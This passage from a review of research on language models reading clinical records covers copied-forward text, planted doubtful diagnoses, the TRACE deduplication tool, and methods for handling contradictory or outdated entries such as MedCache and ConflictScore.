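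The two possible explanations were that models read text written by a model differently from text written by a clinician, or that the summaries contained something the copied notes did not. To distinguish between them, Liu and colleagues had Qwen3.8-27B rewrite each copied problem list in its own words while keeping every finding and its degree of certainty, so that the rewritten notes had a model's wording but a clinician's content. The table gives the change in ROUGE-L for the main reader, in points.

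| Comparison | 10% inserted | 25% inserted | 50% inserted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model's summary against copied note | −0.35 | −0.66 | −0.93 |
| Reworded copy against copied note | −0.07 | −0.07 | 0.00 |
| Model's summary against reworded copy | −0.28 | −0.59 | −0.92 |

Rewording alone had no detectable effect, so the loss came from the content of the summaries.

The loss was modest. With half the record inserted, another model, grading accuracy from 1 to 5, scored the output 0.47 lower than when random copied paragraphs filled the same space, and 0.43 lower than with template text. Liu and colleagues estimated that this was about half the variation between runs for a single summary. The output also became longer. With a quarter of the record inserted, the reader's summaries made about four more claims each, and the share of claims that the clinician's text supported was 3.7 percentage points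 lower than with copied problem lists. The share that contradicted the clinician's text hardly changed, so part of the drop may reflect true details that the clinician had left out. A model's summary of the whole chart brings many such details together, which could lead the next model to include them, though the experiment did not test this.

The good result for copied text also has limits. The records held at most 32,000 tokens before the insertions, less than half the average that Myers and colleagues measured for a hospital stay. The MIMIC-III notes already contained copied-forward text because the researchers removed only exact duplicate notes, so the study compared a repetitive record with a more repetitive one. The researchers tested open-weight models that they could run on their own computers, rather than the strongest models available. Summaries test overall quality, so the result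 may not hold for trial screening, which depends on single facts.

### One doubtful diagnosis in a long record

Liu and colleagues' second experiment shows why an overall score can miss an error in a single fact. They added a diagnosis, worded as a possibility, that nothing in the record supported, and checked whether it appeared in the reader's summary.

For each admission, the researchers picked a condition that was absent from the billing codes and the notes. "Related" conditions often accompany the patient's main diagnosis, and "unrelated" ones rarely do. Qwen3.8-27B first reworded a passage from one note without changing its content, which gave the control record. It then added the condition to the reworded passage with a phrase doctors use for something they have not ruled out, such as "cannot be excluded". The two records differed only in that addition. The researchers counted a case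 when the added diagnosis appeared in the summary of the altered record but not in the summary of the control.

The planted diagnosis reappeared in 24.6 percent of the main reader's summaries when it was related to the main diagnosis and in 16.1 percent when it was unrelated. The difference was not statistically significant. A second grading model gave nearly the same figures, 23.8 and 15.6 percent. Rates for the five other readers in this experiment ranged from 5.8 to 31.2 percent for related conditions and from 2.5 to 23.9 percent for unrelated ones.

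The readers that wrote the most accurate summaries from the unaltered records repeated the diagnosis most often. Gemma-4-31B had the highest accuracy rating and repetition rate, and Nemotron-3.5-Lightning had the lowest of both. A reader that picks up more of the record's details may also pick up the false ones. Shorter planted text also seemed to be repeated less often. Nemotron typically added five or six words and Qwen added sixteen, and the main reader repeated Nemotron's insertions about half as often as Qwen's.

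The models stated the possible condition as confirmed in at most 0.6 percent of cases. The prompt had told them to keep any uncertainty as the notes expressed it, so a model that wrote "possible pulmonary embolism" was following its instructions and repeating an error already in the record. On the usual scores of summary quality, only two of 70 comparisons between altered and control records showed a detectable difference, and both differences were small.

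A clinician among the researchers reviewed 24 pairs of summaries without knowing which came from the altered record, and agreed with the grading model on 22. The clinician judged only 14 of the 24 planted diagnoses to be unsupported, because many of the others were reasonable suspicions given the rest of the chart. Seven of those 14 reappeared in the summary, and the clinician thought five of the seven would probably lead to unnecessary tests or a change in treatment. The sample is small, but it suggests that the 24.6 percent figure includes some diagnoses a careful doctor might have raised anyway.

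This experiment makes the first one less reassuring. ROUGE-L and the quality ratings did not register a false diagnosis in up to a quarter of summaries, so they could also have missed single factual errors caused by copied text. The planted diagnosis also appeared in only one note, whereas in a real chart doctors might paste it into the next ten. Liu and colleagues list combining the two experiments as future work.

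Two of the researchers, Liu and Nguyen, had already found with Capurro and Verspoor that older models were sensitive to repetition. *“Note Bloat” impacts deep learning-based NLP models for clinical prediction tasks* (2022) describes their tests of models they trained on hospital notes to make four kinds of clinical prediction. They report that removing duplicated text usually did little harm and sometimes improved the predictions significantly. They could also turn correct predictions into wrong ones just by adding duplicates of a patient's notes.

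The two findings are compatible. A model trained to predict an outcome also learns how long and repetitive its training text is, so added duplicates make a record unlike the records it was trained on. The 2026 readers had no such training and followed written instructions instead. The 2022 duplicates were also intended to make the models fail, whereas the 2026 insertions were random. The older result may be the more relevant warning for a screening system trained on labelled records.

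### TRACE, step by step

TRACE (Template Reuse And Copied Elements), an open-source program built by Cahoon and colleagues, strips repeated text from notes before a model reads them. It starts with the record system's log of where text came from, whereas earlier programs compared notes with each other and removed whatever matched.

Epic's database lists which templates a doctor used in a note and which older notes the doctor pasted from. It does not mark the words that came from each source, so TRACE has to find them:

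1. For each note, it fetches the text of the listed templates and source notes.
2. It compares each source with the finished note using the Ratcliff–Obershelp algorithm. This finds the longest run of characters that the two texts share, then repeats the search in the text to the left and right of that run until no matches remain.
3. It pools the matches from all sources, joins any that only white space separates, and discards those shorter than 50 characters.
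4. It deletes all the template text. For copied text, it keeps the first occurrence and deletes the later ones.

In an invented example of the matching, a doctor in June pastes a line from the March note and updates the blood sugar result.

```
March: Type 2 diabetes, HbA1c 8.1, continue metformin 1 g twice daily. Recheck in 3 months.
June:  Type 2 diabetes, HbA1c 7.4, continue metformin 1 g twice daily. Recheck in 3 months.
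```

The longest shared run starts at the comma after the result and continues to the end of the line. It has 58 characters, so TRACE deletes it from the June note. The shared text before the result has only 23 characters, which is below the minimum length, so it stays. The June note becomes "Type 2 diabetes, HbA1c 7.4", which keeps the new result readable. Without the minimum length, TRACE would also have deleted the words before the number.

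Some notes are missing from the log because they come from other hospitals or predate it, and public datasets such as MIMIC-III have no log at all. TRACE therefore runs a frequency module afterwards on all notes. The module splits the text at full stops and line breaks, ignores capitalization and extra spaces, and considers only pieces with at least 50 non-space characters. If a piece occurs in the notes of more than five patients, the module treats it as template text and deletes it. If it occurs more than once in the notes of a single patient, the module treats it as copied and keeps only the first occurrence.

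On the 1,000 complete Stanford records, which contained 435,797 notes, TRACE removed 47.3 percent of all characters. The average reduction per patient was 38.9 percent, because long records have more to remove. TRACE removed 24 to 31 percent from three groups of Stanford patients whose notes covered a shorter period or a single admission, and 12 percent from MIMIC-III, where only the frequency module could run. The computing cost for all 1,000 records was $4.47.

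### How well TRACE finds repeated text

Cahoon and colleagues tested how well TRACE detects template text on 100 notes in which a physician had made the final decision on the origin of every character. Using the log alone, TRACE had a precision of 0.96 (the share of flagged characters that came from a template) and a recall of 0.84 (the share of template text it found). Adding the frequency module raised recall to 0.86 but lowered precision to 0.88. Part of that drop is artificial, because the physician's labels covered only the templates named in the log, so any other template text the module found counted as a mistake.

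They also tried other minimum lengths. The figures are for the log and the frequency module together.

| Minimum length | Text removed | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 characters | 49.0% | 0.88 | 0.88 |
| 50 characters | 47.3% | 0.88 | 0.86 |
| 75 characters | 45.1% | 0.89 | 0.79 |

The choice of 50 hardly matters compared with 25, but at 75 the program misses noticeably more.

In a separate check, two physicians examined 150 passages flagged by each part of TRACE, without knowing how the passages had been chosen. They judged that the notes' authors had written 0.3 to 6.6 percent of the characters in the flagged passages, compared with 15 to 24 percent in randomly chosen ones.

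These tests cover only template text, but 77 percent of the characters TRACE flagged in the 1,000 records were copied, and another 3 percent were both copied and templated. Nobody has measured precision or recall for the copied passages. Cahoon and colleagues explain that the log does not show exactly which words a doctor pasted and that short overlaps can arise by chance. They add that a mistake matters less with copied text because one copy of the passage always remains.

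### Whether answers stay as accurate

Cahoon and colleagues tested whether a model still finds the right facts in trimmed notes. They gave Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro the original and the trimmed notes of 276 liver transplant patients and asked about 13 conditions that clinicians had already checked by hand. They did the same for seven facts about 100 deliveries. With trimmed notes, average F1 was 0.004 higher for the transplant patients and 0.009 lower for the deliveries. Deleting the same amount of text at random gave worse results than TRACE.

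The researchers counted TRACE as "non-inferior" if the data ruled out a loss of 0.05 or more, and it passed in all nine comparisons, which also included predictions of survival, bleeding and readmission. They chose the 0.05 margin after seeing the first results, which is normally a serious weakness because a margin chosen late can be fitted to the outcome. Here the choice made little difference because the lowest bound of the nine confidence intervals was −0.033, so TRACE would also have passed with a margin of 0.035.

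However, averages can hide losses on individual facts. F1 fell by about 0.03 for three of the seven facts about deliveries, including the mode of delivery, and the sample of 100 deliveries was too small to rule out a loss of 0.07 on each of them. When predicting readmission, the classifiers found more of the patients who would return to hospital but also raised more false alarms. For bleeding after childbirth, they found fewer cases and raised fewer false alarms.

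The choice of questions probably also favoured trimming. Most of the 13 transplant questions were about lasting conditions such as cirrhosis, hepatitis C and high blood pressure. One mention anywhere in the record is enough to answer these, so deleting later copies doesn't affect the answer. Many eligibility criteria instead concern the present or the past few months.

### Other ways of removing duplicates

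*Finding Potential Adverse Events in the Unstructured Text* describes joining every note from each MIMIC-III admission in date order, then deleting repeated paragraphs, sentences and lists with a ready-made package called Bloatectomy. The purpose was to count words accurately and make the text easier to read. Cahoon and colleagues list older methods, including counting the edits needed to turn one note into the next and dropping whole notes that closely resemble others.

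Landi, Alleva and colleagues (2023), in *Clinical Text Deduplication Practices for Efficient Pretraining and Improved Clinical Tasks*, asked how much repeated text is worthless. They searched about four million intensive care notes from Boston and New York for passages repeated word for word. With two physicians' help, they trained a classifier to recognise repeated sentences that contain nothing about the patient's condition, such as a senior doctor's statement of agreement, contact details, and advice to come back if chest pain or a fever develops. Deleting the advice to come back might prevent errors in trial screening, since it mentions symptoms the patient does not have.

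About 97 percent of the sentences the classifier marked as irrelevant were in fact irrelevant. But deleting those sentences, along with all repetition inside single notes, saved only 1.6 percent of the tokens, while deleting every duplicate saved 41 percent. Nearly all of the savings therefore come from repeated sentences that have clinical content.

Landi and colleagues also found that removing duplicates did not lower smaller language models' scores on classifying patients' smoking status. But that task uses one note per patient, so the result can't show what happens when deduplication removes a sentence from the later notes in a joined record.

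### When the first copy is not enough

In an invented example, a man's record contains three notes, and the current date is January 2024. The criterion DIETSUPP-2MOS asks whether he has taken a dietary supplement in the past two months.

| Date | Note as written | Note after removing later copies |
|---|---|---|
| February 2023 | Takes fish oil 1 g daily and a multivitamin every morning with breakfast. | Takes fish oil 1 g daily and a multivitamin every morning with breakfast. |
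| July 2023 | Takes fish oil 1 g daily and a multivitamin every morning with breakfast. Knee pain after a fall. | Knee pain after a fall. |
| January 2024 | Takes fish oil 1 g daily and a multivitamin every morning with breakfast. Reviewed with patient, no changes. | Reviewed with patient, no changes. |

The sentence about supplements has 60 characters, not counting spaces and the full stop, so TRACE's frequency module would delete it from the second and third notes. The original record supports the answer "met", because the doctor went through the list with the patient in January. In the trimmed record, the latest mention of a supplement is eleven months old, so a model that applies the time window strictly would answer "not met". The remark "no changes" stays because it is too short to delete, but the note no longer contains anything for it to refer to.

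Suppose instead that the man stopped taking supplements in September and that the doctor pasted the January list without asking him. The sentence about supplements would be identical, but the original record would lead to the wrong answer and the trimmed one to the right answer. Somebody may or may not have checked a pasted sentence again, but removing the later copies treats them all as unchecked.

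The effect of losing later mentions depends on the question and the instructions. When a patient's notes exceeded Gemini's one-million-token window, Cahoon and colleagues sent them in batches and told the model to leave an earlier answer unchanged unless newer notes gave clear evidence against it. Under that rule, a diagnosis of hepatitis C from the first batch stands even if TRACE has deleted every later mention. The rule doesn't help when the question covers only a two-month window, because the lack of a recent mention then changes the answer.

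Keeping the last copy instead of the first would fix the supplement example. It would also erase the evidence of when something began, which a trial needs if it requires, say, three months on a stable dose. A better option might be to keep the first copy and add the dates of the deleted ones:

```
February 2023: Takes fish oil 1 g daily and a multivitamin every morning with breakfast.
               [Same sentence in notes of July 2023 and January 2024]
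```

This would save little space on a short sentence but a lot on a pasted page. The prompt would show both when the statement first appeared and that it was still in the chart in January, though the model would still have to infer whether the doctor had checked it. Cahoon and colleagues did not test such a marker. *Removing Temporal Note Redundancy Improves Multimodal Reinforcement Learning for Medicine* (2026) addresses the related problem of separating repeated from new text at each point in time, for an intensive-care program that learns to make decisions about mechanical ventilation.

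## Contradictory and outdated entries: how they arise and how models handle them

A prompt that combines many clinical notes often contains statements that cannot both be true of the patient today. The model has to choose between them, and the right choice depends on why they differ.

### Six causes of conflict

The examples in the table are invented.

| Cause | Example | How to settle it |
|---|---|---|
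| Real change over time | HbA1c was 8.2 percent in June and 9.9 percent the next March. | Keep both values with their dates. The question decides which one counts. |
| Stale entry copied forward | The problem list still includes pneumonia two years after the patient recovered. | Find out when someone last checked the statement, and ignore the dates of later copies. |
| Provisional diagnosis, later revised | The admission note has "possible pulmonary embolism" (a clot in the lung). A scan the next day shows no clot. | Use the scan result for the whole period, because the patient never had the clot. |
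| Disagreement between clinicians | A cardiologist blames chest pain on angina, and a gastroenterologist blames acid reflux. | Keep both opinions until a test or the responsible doctor decides. |
| Plain error | A progress note records a left foot amputation. The surgeon removed the right foot. | Check the original source, here the operation report, whatever the dates. |
| Mismatch between notes and tables | A clinic letter stops a blood thinner that the medication table still lists as active. | Work out which source staff keep up to date for that kind of fact. |

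A change in a patient's condition and a revised diagnosis look alike in the notes because both make a later note contradict an earlier one, but only a revision means the earlier note was wrong. If HbA1c rises from 8.2 to 9.9, the value of 8.2 is still correct for the day of that test. If a scan shows that a suspected clot was never there, the admission note was wrong when it was written. A patient who recovered from a clot therefore has a history of pulmonary embolism, but a patient whose scan ruled one out does not. A model that repeats the old suspicion, as several did in Liu, Nguyen and Gurgenci's experiment with planted diagnoses, can wrongly give the second patient that history.

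When clinicians paste text from note to note and entries conflict, the newest or most repeated entry is not necessarily correct. For example, ten notes may name the wrong foot while only the operation report names the correct one.

Clinic notes and medication tables can differ even when no one has made a mistake. *Characterizing Treatment-Context Medication Evidence Across Clinic Notes and Structured EHR Medication History* (2026) points out that doctors often write in a clinic note about starting, stopping or holding a medicine when the medication table for the same visit has no such entry. A program that finds a drug only in the note may therefore have read the note correctly.

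### Why the latest note can be wrong

The simplest rule for settling conflicts is to trust the latest note. This works for a quantity that changes, such as weight, if someone measured it for that note, but it fails for lasting facts.

Suppose a 2015 letter describes throat swelling after penicillin, and a 2024 emergency note contains the template phrase "no known allergies". Trusting the newest entry would discard an allergy the patient probably still has. *Detecting Clinical Discrepancies in Health Coaching Agents* (Pugh, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes a program built at the company Verily that compares what patients tell a health coach with their medical records. Its prompt instructs the model to place less confidence in a two-year-old medication list but to give an allergy full weight whatever its age. A recorded allergy can turn out to be wrong, but it takes a test to show that.

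A record that lists no allergies can also mean several things. Pissarra and Souza (2026), in *Generated Context versus Governed State*, distinguish four: nobody asked, the patient reported none, a test was negative, or the allergy list is in a system that this hospital cannot open. They argue that each justifies a different clinical action, and that software hides these differences when it shows all four as "no known allergies".

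Past events cause the same problem. If a woman had a bowel resection in 2009, she meets the n2c2 criterion ABDOMINAL for the rest of her life, even if none of her notes since 2020 mentions it. Neither a later operation nor a template line such as "no past surgical history" changes that.

The latest note can also come from someone who lacks recent information. In an example from Pissarra and Souza, a hospital's discharge list includes apixaban, a blood thinner. A primary-care clinic that may not have known about the hospital stay later updates its own list, which has no apixaban. Under the latest-note rule, the patient is not taking a blood thinner, and a mistake about that could be dangerous before surgery. Sorting notes by the date of writing can also put old results after newer ones, as when a doctor writes a discharge summary thirty days after the events in it.

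### What clinicians found in GPT-4's explanations

Outdated facts were among the most common problems clinicians found in GPT-4's reasoning on the n2c2 dataset. In a study by Wornow and colleagues, two clinicians compared a sample of the model's rationales with the patients' notes and rated each one correct, partially correct or incorrect. Each prompt contained a patient's merged notes and one criterion, so GPT-4 had both the older and newer entries available.

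| GPT-4's verdict, judged by the n2c2 label | Rationale correct | Partially correct | Incorrect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 89% | 8% | 3% |
| Wrong | 67% | 8% | 25% |

The clinicians named three common types of error. GPT-4 picked up outdated medicines and laboratory values, such as HbA1c, when several notes mentioned them. It misjudged which language a patient spoke, and it gave too much or too little weight to signs of heart disease. Wornow and colleagues did not count the errors of each type, so the share due to outdated facts is unknown.

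Surprisingly, the clinicians found nothing wrong with two thirds of the explanations for verdicts that are mistakes according to the n2c2 labels (second row of the table). Wornow and colleagues conclude that in these cases either the label was wrong or clinicians could reasonably disagree. Both are plausible, since the two experts who labelled the dataset often disagreed with each other.

The size of the sample is unclear. Wornow and colleagues give it as 486 rationales in their methods and 468 in their results, which looks like two swapped digits, but neither number fits their sampling plan. For each of the thirteen criteria, they planned to take 20 correct verdicts and 20 incorrect ones, or all the incorrect ones if there were fewer than 20. The plan therefore calls for 260 correct verdicts. In this layout, GPT-4's published scores imply only about 90 incorrect verdicts across the 86 test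 patients, so the plan would yield at most about 350 rationales. The sample may have included training patients, but they do not mention any. The percentages are reliable enough to show that outdated facts are a real problem, but not to compare criteria.

### One patient with three HbA1c values

Whether an outdated value matters depends on how the trial's eligibility criterion is worded. In a hypothetical example, a coordinator screens a man with diabetes in January 2024 for a trial that accepts HbA1c between 6.5 and 9.5 percent. His notes contain three HbA1c results.

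| Date of note | HbA1c | Within 6.5 to 9.5 percent? |
|---|---|---|
| November 2021 | 10.6% | No |
| June 2022 | 8.2% | Yes |
| March 2023 | 9.9% | No |

Three versions of the criterion lead to three different answers.

| Wording | Value that decides | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Any value in range | 8.2% (June 2022) | Met |
| Most recent value in range | 9.9% (March 2023) | Not met |
| Value in range within the past six months | None | Unknown until he has a new test |

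The n2c2 dataset uses the first wording. Wornow and colleagues reprint the official definition, which they say is verbatim from the organisers' 2019 paper: "Any hemoglobin A1c (HbA1c) value between 6.5% and 9.5%". They kept this definition unchanged in their improved prompts.

On n2c2, the man qualifies because of a 19-month-old result, although his latest result is too high for the trial. A model that mistakes the old result for his current one still gets the right answer, while a model that uses the latest result, as a doctor probably would, gets the wrong one. A good score on this criterion therefore doesn't show that a model can set aside outdated values, as it would need to for a trial that requires current blood sugar control.

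Copied text makes the second wording harder to apply. If the doctor who wrote the March 2023 note had also pasted in a line from June, "HbA1c 8.2, continue metformin", the note would contain two values. A model that took the pasted value as the March result would answer "met" instead of "not met". Under the n2c2 wording, the same misreading would not change the answer.

With the third wording, the answer depends on the date the model counts back from. Wornow and colleagues used the date of the last note, which makes sense for a research dataset with no screening date. For this man, the six months would run from September 2022 to March 2023 and include the 9.9, so the answer would be "not met", which hides that he has had no test for ten months. In a hospital, the prompt should contain the date of screening.

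### Checking notes against tables

In *Towards Error-Free EHRs*, Kwon, Kim and colleagues (2026) tested whether models can tell when a note disagrees with the record's tables. Their dataset, EHR-ReasonCon, contains 38 real discharge summaries, 33 physician notes and 34 nursing notes from MIMIC-III. Eight trained annotators marked 8,042 items that should have a counterpart in one of 14 tables, then checked the tables and labelled each item consistent or inconsistent. Two annotators worked on every note and consulted doctors on difficult cases.

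In total, 2,195 items, or 27 percent, were labelled as inconsistent. The share was 42 percent in discharge summaries, 16 percent in physician notes and 17 percent in nursing notes. "Inconsistent" means that the tables did not support the statement. The statement may still be true, since the fact may never have been entered in a table.

Many of the checks require more than matching a number. If a note describes a fever that settled after antibiotics, the checker has to find the temperatures and the doses and compare their times. The program that Kwon and colleagues built for this, EHR-Inspector, works in four steps:

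1. A language model splits the note by topic and converts phrases such as "postoperative day 3" into dates.
2. It picks out the items that could appear in a table.
3. It marks each item as past, active or planned, and keeps only the active ones.
4. It searches the tables for each remaining item and labels the item as consistent or inconsistent.

The third step prevents false conflicts. The tables mostly cover the current hospital stay, so a heart attack from ten years ago or a scan planned for next week would have no entry and look like an inconsistency. When Kwon and colleagues removed this step, precision fell from 72 to 63 percent, while recall rose only from 77 to 80 percent. Recall here is the share of all annotated items that the program both found and labelled correctly, not the share of inconsistencies it caught.

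Results varied greatly depending on which language model the program used. The figures below are for discharge summaries, graded under the more lenient of two schemes.

| Model | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS 20B | 30% | 59% |
| MedGemma 27B | 49% | 45% |
| Qwen3 32B | 56% | 65% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 77% | 72% |

Under the stricter scheme, Gemini's figures fell to 69 and 63 percent. MedGemma did not outperform the general models despite its medical training. In samples of 100 errors per model, the most common mistake was to stop searching the tables and draw a conclusion before finding enough evidence. All four models are well behind the best models of late 2026, so these scores are a poor guide to how a current model would do. The frequency of inconsistent items depends less on the model, and it is high enough that anyone who adds table data to a prompt of notes should expect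 many apparent conflicts.

### Old values in long records

Chan, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *MedCache*, measured how often a model answers with an outdated fact. Their test, LEMMA-Bench, also uses real hospital data, from 91 patients in MIMIC-IV (the successor to MIMIC-III) who each had at least eight admissions. The records span almost six years on average and include about 2,100 laboratory results per patient, along with prescriptions, discharge summaries and radiology reports. Experts wrote 188 multiple-choice questions, of which 82 require a single fact, 46 require evidence from several dates, and 60 require combining evidence from different medical specialties.

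Chan and colleagues compared eight existing methods of giving a patient's history to an open model, Qwen 3.6-35B-A3B. One put the raw history in the prompt. The others searched it, stored extracted facts or divided the work among several copies of the model. With the raw history, the model answered correctly 70.5 percent of the time, and 55 percent of its errors came from outdated evidence, 41 percent from missed evidence and 4 percent from invented evidence. Outdated evidence was the largest source of errors for seven of the eight methods, and its share reached 80 percent in one.

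One question was about a patient's most recent partial thromboplastin time, a measure of how quickly blood clots. The correct value was 38.6 seconds, but three systems, including the one with the raw history, returned 102.8 seconds, an earlier result from the same admission. Because the record contains that value for the same test, someone checking the answer against it might accept the error.

Chan and colleagues propose a remedy, also called *MedCache*. A program converts each entry into a fact with a value, a source, the time of the event, the time it became available and the period for which it is valid. When a question arrives, the program selects the facts valid at that moment. For measurements that change, it also keeps a limited run of earlier values to show the model the trend. A separate step picks the specialties whose facts are relevant to the question.

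In a test that removed one component of MedCache at a time, the full version answered 92.0 percent of the questions correctly. Without the validity step, accuracy fell to 84.0 percent. Most of the loss was on questions that needed evidence from several dates, where accuracy fell from 93.5 to 71.7 percent. This is a large drop, but there were only 46 such questions, and the difference was ten of them.

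In another test, Chan and colleagues added outdated laboratory values and facts from unrelated specialties to the records, after checking that the additions did not change the right answers.

| System | Original record | 8 old values, 40 unrelated facts, up to 20 and 100 |
|---|---|---|
| MedCache | 70.8% | 70.8% |
| Retrieval by similarity | 54.2% | 20.8% at the highest level |
| Full record | 41.7% | 33.3% at the highest level |

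Every score in this test is a multiple of 1/24, which suggests that it had only 24 questions. If so, the score with the full record fell by two questions, which is too few to show that old values do harm on their own. The score with retrieval would have fallen by eight questions, which is harder to dismiss.

The gains may not carry over to long free-text notes. Chan and colleagues also ran MedCache on two sets of questions about clinical documents. On EHRNoteQA, which uses discharge summaries, it scored 63 percent, against 75 percent when the model read everything. On LongHealth, which uses invented patient cases, the scores were 44 and 82 percent, respectively. MedCache did better only after the researchers added other patients' documents. When they filtered those out by patient identity, reading everything was again more accurate, at 74 percent against 64 on EHRNoteQA and 82 against 44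 on LongHealth. The most likely reason is that breaking a note into facts loses some of its content, though Chan and colleagues did not test this. LEMMA-Bench also has few of the daily notes that clinicians copy most. Kwon and colleagues used the older MIMIC-III because MIMIC-IV lacks physician and nursing notes.

*A Living Benchmark for Information Retrieval from Electronic Health Records* (2026) also used real notes and found a similar result. It evaluated nine models on the long records of patients with complex illnesses, and their performance dropped substantially when a question required evidence from several visits or following a condition over time.

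### Whether answers admit a conflict

A model can read two contradictory statements correctly and still report only one. *ConflictScore* (Liu, Halfaker and colleagues, 2026) presents a way to measure this, using general questions with web and encyclopaedia passages but no patient notes.

The method breaks an answer into single claims and uses a language model to compare each claim with each source document. The possible labels are "supports", "contradicts" and "irrelevant". A claim counts as conflicted if at least one document supports it and at least one contradicts it. One score is the share of claims that are conflicted. The other measures how lopsided the disagreement is. For each claim it takes

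contradicting documents / (supporting documents + contradicting documents)

and averages the result over all claims. If three notes support "takes aspirin" and one contradicts it, the claim is conflicted and has a ratio of 0.25. Lower scores are better, since an answer that mentions both sides should contain fewer claims that any source contradicts.

To test whether the method finds conflicts, the researchers assembled ConflictBench, a set of 2,293 claims with documents, 1,280 of them in conflict. With Gemini 3.5 Flash doing the comparison, the method labeled 93 percent of the set correctly. They examined 50 errors by hand and found that 28 were mistakes in the original labels, some because the recorded answer was out of date.

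They then asked three models to write short reports on 100 contested topics, using passages that disagreed. One prompt did not mention disagreement, another asked the model to be cautious and acknowledge conflicts, and a third gave detailed rules for doing so. The table shows the share of claims in conflict.

| Model | Plain prompt | Asked to be cautious | Detailed rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-Mini | 51% | 50% | 50% |
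| GPT-5.4-Nano | 53% | 51% | 51% |
| Qwen3-32B | 54% | 52% | 56% |

About half the claims stayed in conflict regardless of the prompt. This may be partly due to the scoring. If a report attributes opposing views to two sources, the scoring method can split the sentence into two claims and count both as one-sided, even though the reader has seen both views. Liu, Halfaker and colleagues suggest this as a reason the detailed rules did not help more.

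Showing models the specific conflicts worked better than asking them to be careful. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that people often get wrong because of common misconceptions, four models first answered from search results, then answered again after being given a list of the conflicts that the method had found. Accuracy rose by 1.0 to 4.1 percentage points and was 0.8 to 2.2 points higher than with a prompt that only asked for careful use of evidence.

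The method treats all sources as equally reliable, which in one case led to an error. A model correctly answered that chewing gum is not itself illegal in Singapore, then changed its answer because most of the documents stated otherwise. Patient records would make this problem worse, because the method would count each pasted copy of a mistake as a separate supporting document. The method also compares every claim with every document, so checking an answer with 20 claims against a hospital stay with 110 notes would take 2,200 comparisons.

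Two other studies used published or reference documents about diseases and treatments. In *Contradictions in Context* (2025), the average score for word overlap between five models' answers and the reference answers fell by 18.2 percent when the documents contradicted each other. *HealthContradict* (2025) tested models of 1 to 8 billion parameters, which are very small by current standards, and reports that those adapted to biomedical text were better at resisting incorrect documents. Neither study tested the main difficulty in patient records, where two contradictory statements may both have been correct when written.

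### Replacing outdated facts by rule

Models are prone to error when choosing between old and new facts, so some developers filter out outdated facts before the model sees them. *Temporal Validity in Retrieval Memory* (Yadav, 2026) describes one such system, MemStrata, built for software projects. It stores each fact as a subject, a relation and a value, such as "service, port, 8000". If a new fact has the same subject and relation but a different value, MemStrata marks the old one as replaced and records when it stopped being valid. The old fact stays in storage, but searches no longer return it.

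A simpler approach would be to look for new sentences that closely resemble old ones. Yadav tested this on 98 pairs of statements with the usual measure of text similarity, which has a maximum of 1. Contradictory pairs scored 0.81 on average and pairs that repeated the same fact scored 0.80, so the measure cannot be used to distinguish updates from repetitions. The same would hold for clinical values, since "HbA1c 8.2" and "HbA1c 9.9" differ by one number, while two doctors may describe the same result in different words.

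MemStrata did well on facts that change in a regular way. On four small test sets, each with 20 to 30 changes to software settings and names, it answered 95 to 100 percent of the questions correctly. Ordinary retrieval scored 20 to 47 percent, partly because the model often declined to answer. When Yadav required an answer, the model gave the outdated value 15 to 40 percent of the time with ordinary retrieval and 0 to 3 percent of the time with MemStrata.

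However, the test sentences were templates in which only one value changed. The program caught about 97 percent of these replacements, but successful extraction fell to about 44 percent on contradictions in more natural language. Yadav considered the natural-language test set flawed and left it out of the main results, so the 44 percent is only a rough guide. Yadav's company develops the program, and nobody has run it on clinical notes.

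Clinical sentences are probably harder still. Pissarra and Souza discuss one in which a doctor holds lisinopril, a blood pressure drug, because of worsening kidney function, plans a blood test for Monday, and will restart the drug at half the dose if the result is stable. The sentence contains a trend, a reason, an action, a plan and a condition. A program that extracts only "lisinopril, status, held" omits the plan to restart, and one that extracts "lisinopril, dose, half" records a dose change that has not happened.

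The replacement rule also needs medical knowledge, because somebody has to decide which kinds of fact replace one another and which accumulate. A new HbA1c value replaces the old one, but if the program stored operations in the same way, a hernia repair in 2021 would replace the bowel resection of 2009. Even for medicines, the date may not show which entry is current. The January 2024 note about the invented aspirin patient contains both the imported list with aspirin on it and her statement that she never went back to taking it.

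Pugh and colleagues' program keeps the patient's statements separate from the medical record and flags any mismatch instead of replacing information automatically. They tested it on 26 patients, with 432 real coaching conversations and 243 artificial ones that each contained a planned discrepancy. The medical records were also artificial.

GPT-4o found 84.4 percent of the discrepancies when it was given accurate summaries of what the patients had told the coach. When it had to extract those statements from the conversations itself, it found 70.8 percent, mainly because it lost details such as the name of a drug. A newer model, GPT-5.4, found 73.3 percent with the accurate summaries and 56.4 percent with its own extraction, and was more inclined to judge that there was no discrepancy. For both models, most of the difficulty was in extracting facts from ordinary language, which a better rule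 for comparing those facts would not fix.

### Keeping conflicts visible

Pissarra and Souza propose "managed consistency", in which software detects contradictions, keeps all the evidence, and leaves each conflict open until new evidence or a person settles it. They argue against trying to produce a record free of contradictions. Doctors disagree, tests disagree, and paperwork arrives late, so a contradiction is often an accurate picture of what is known. Software that forces the evidence into one version has to discard some of it, and nobody can later find out what it discarded. Under their proposal, the software marks outdated statements as superseded instead of deleting them. It also records four times for every fact: when the event happened, when someone wrote it down, when it reached the system, and when the system first took it into account.

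For the aspirin patient, the result might look like this in a prompt:

```
Aspirin 81 mg daily: does she take it now?
  March 2022      started after heart attack    cardiology letter
  June 2023       held, bleeding ulcer          discharge summary
  September 2023  restart allowed               gastroenterology letter
  January 2024    on medication list            filled in by software
  January 2024    patient never restarted       family doctor
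  Status: last two entries conflict
```

A model or a coordinator can see from this layout that the list came from software and the contrary statement from the patient. A single line such as "aspirin: active" would hide both sources. The layout also keeps the 2022 entry, so they can still tell whether she has ever taken aspirin to prevent a heart attack.

The safety argument is persuasive, but no experiment supports it. Pissarra and Souza claim no empirical result and leave open whether such a system answers more consistently than a model that reads the whole record. They also work for a company that builds this kind of software. The nearest support comes from *ConflictScore*, where models improved at general question answering when given a list of specific conflicts.

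The main practical objection to keeping conflicts visible is that annotators found about 21 inconsistent items per note in EHR-ReasonCon, and a coordinator could not review that many for every note of every candidate. The system would have to show only the conflicts that could change the answer to the question. For the man with three HbA1c values, it would show none if the wording is "any value in range", and the pasted 8.2 beside the new 9.9 if the wording is "most recent value".

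## When the notes do not fit: truncation and its effects

A model can compare an old statement with a newer one only if both are in the prompt. When the joined notes exceed the context window, or a limit the researcher has set, one of the statements may be cut off.

### How long real records are

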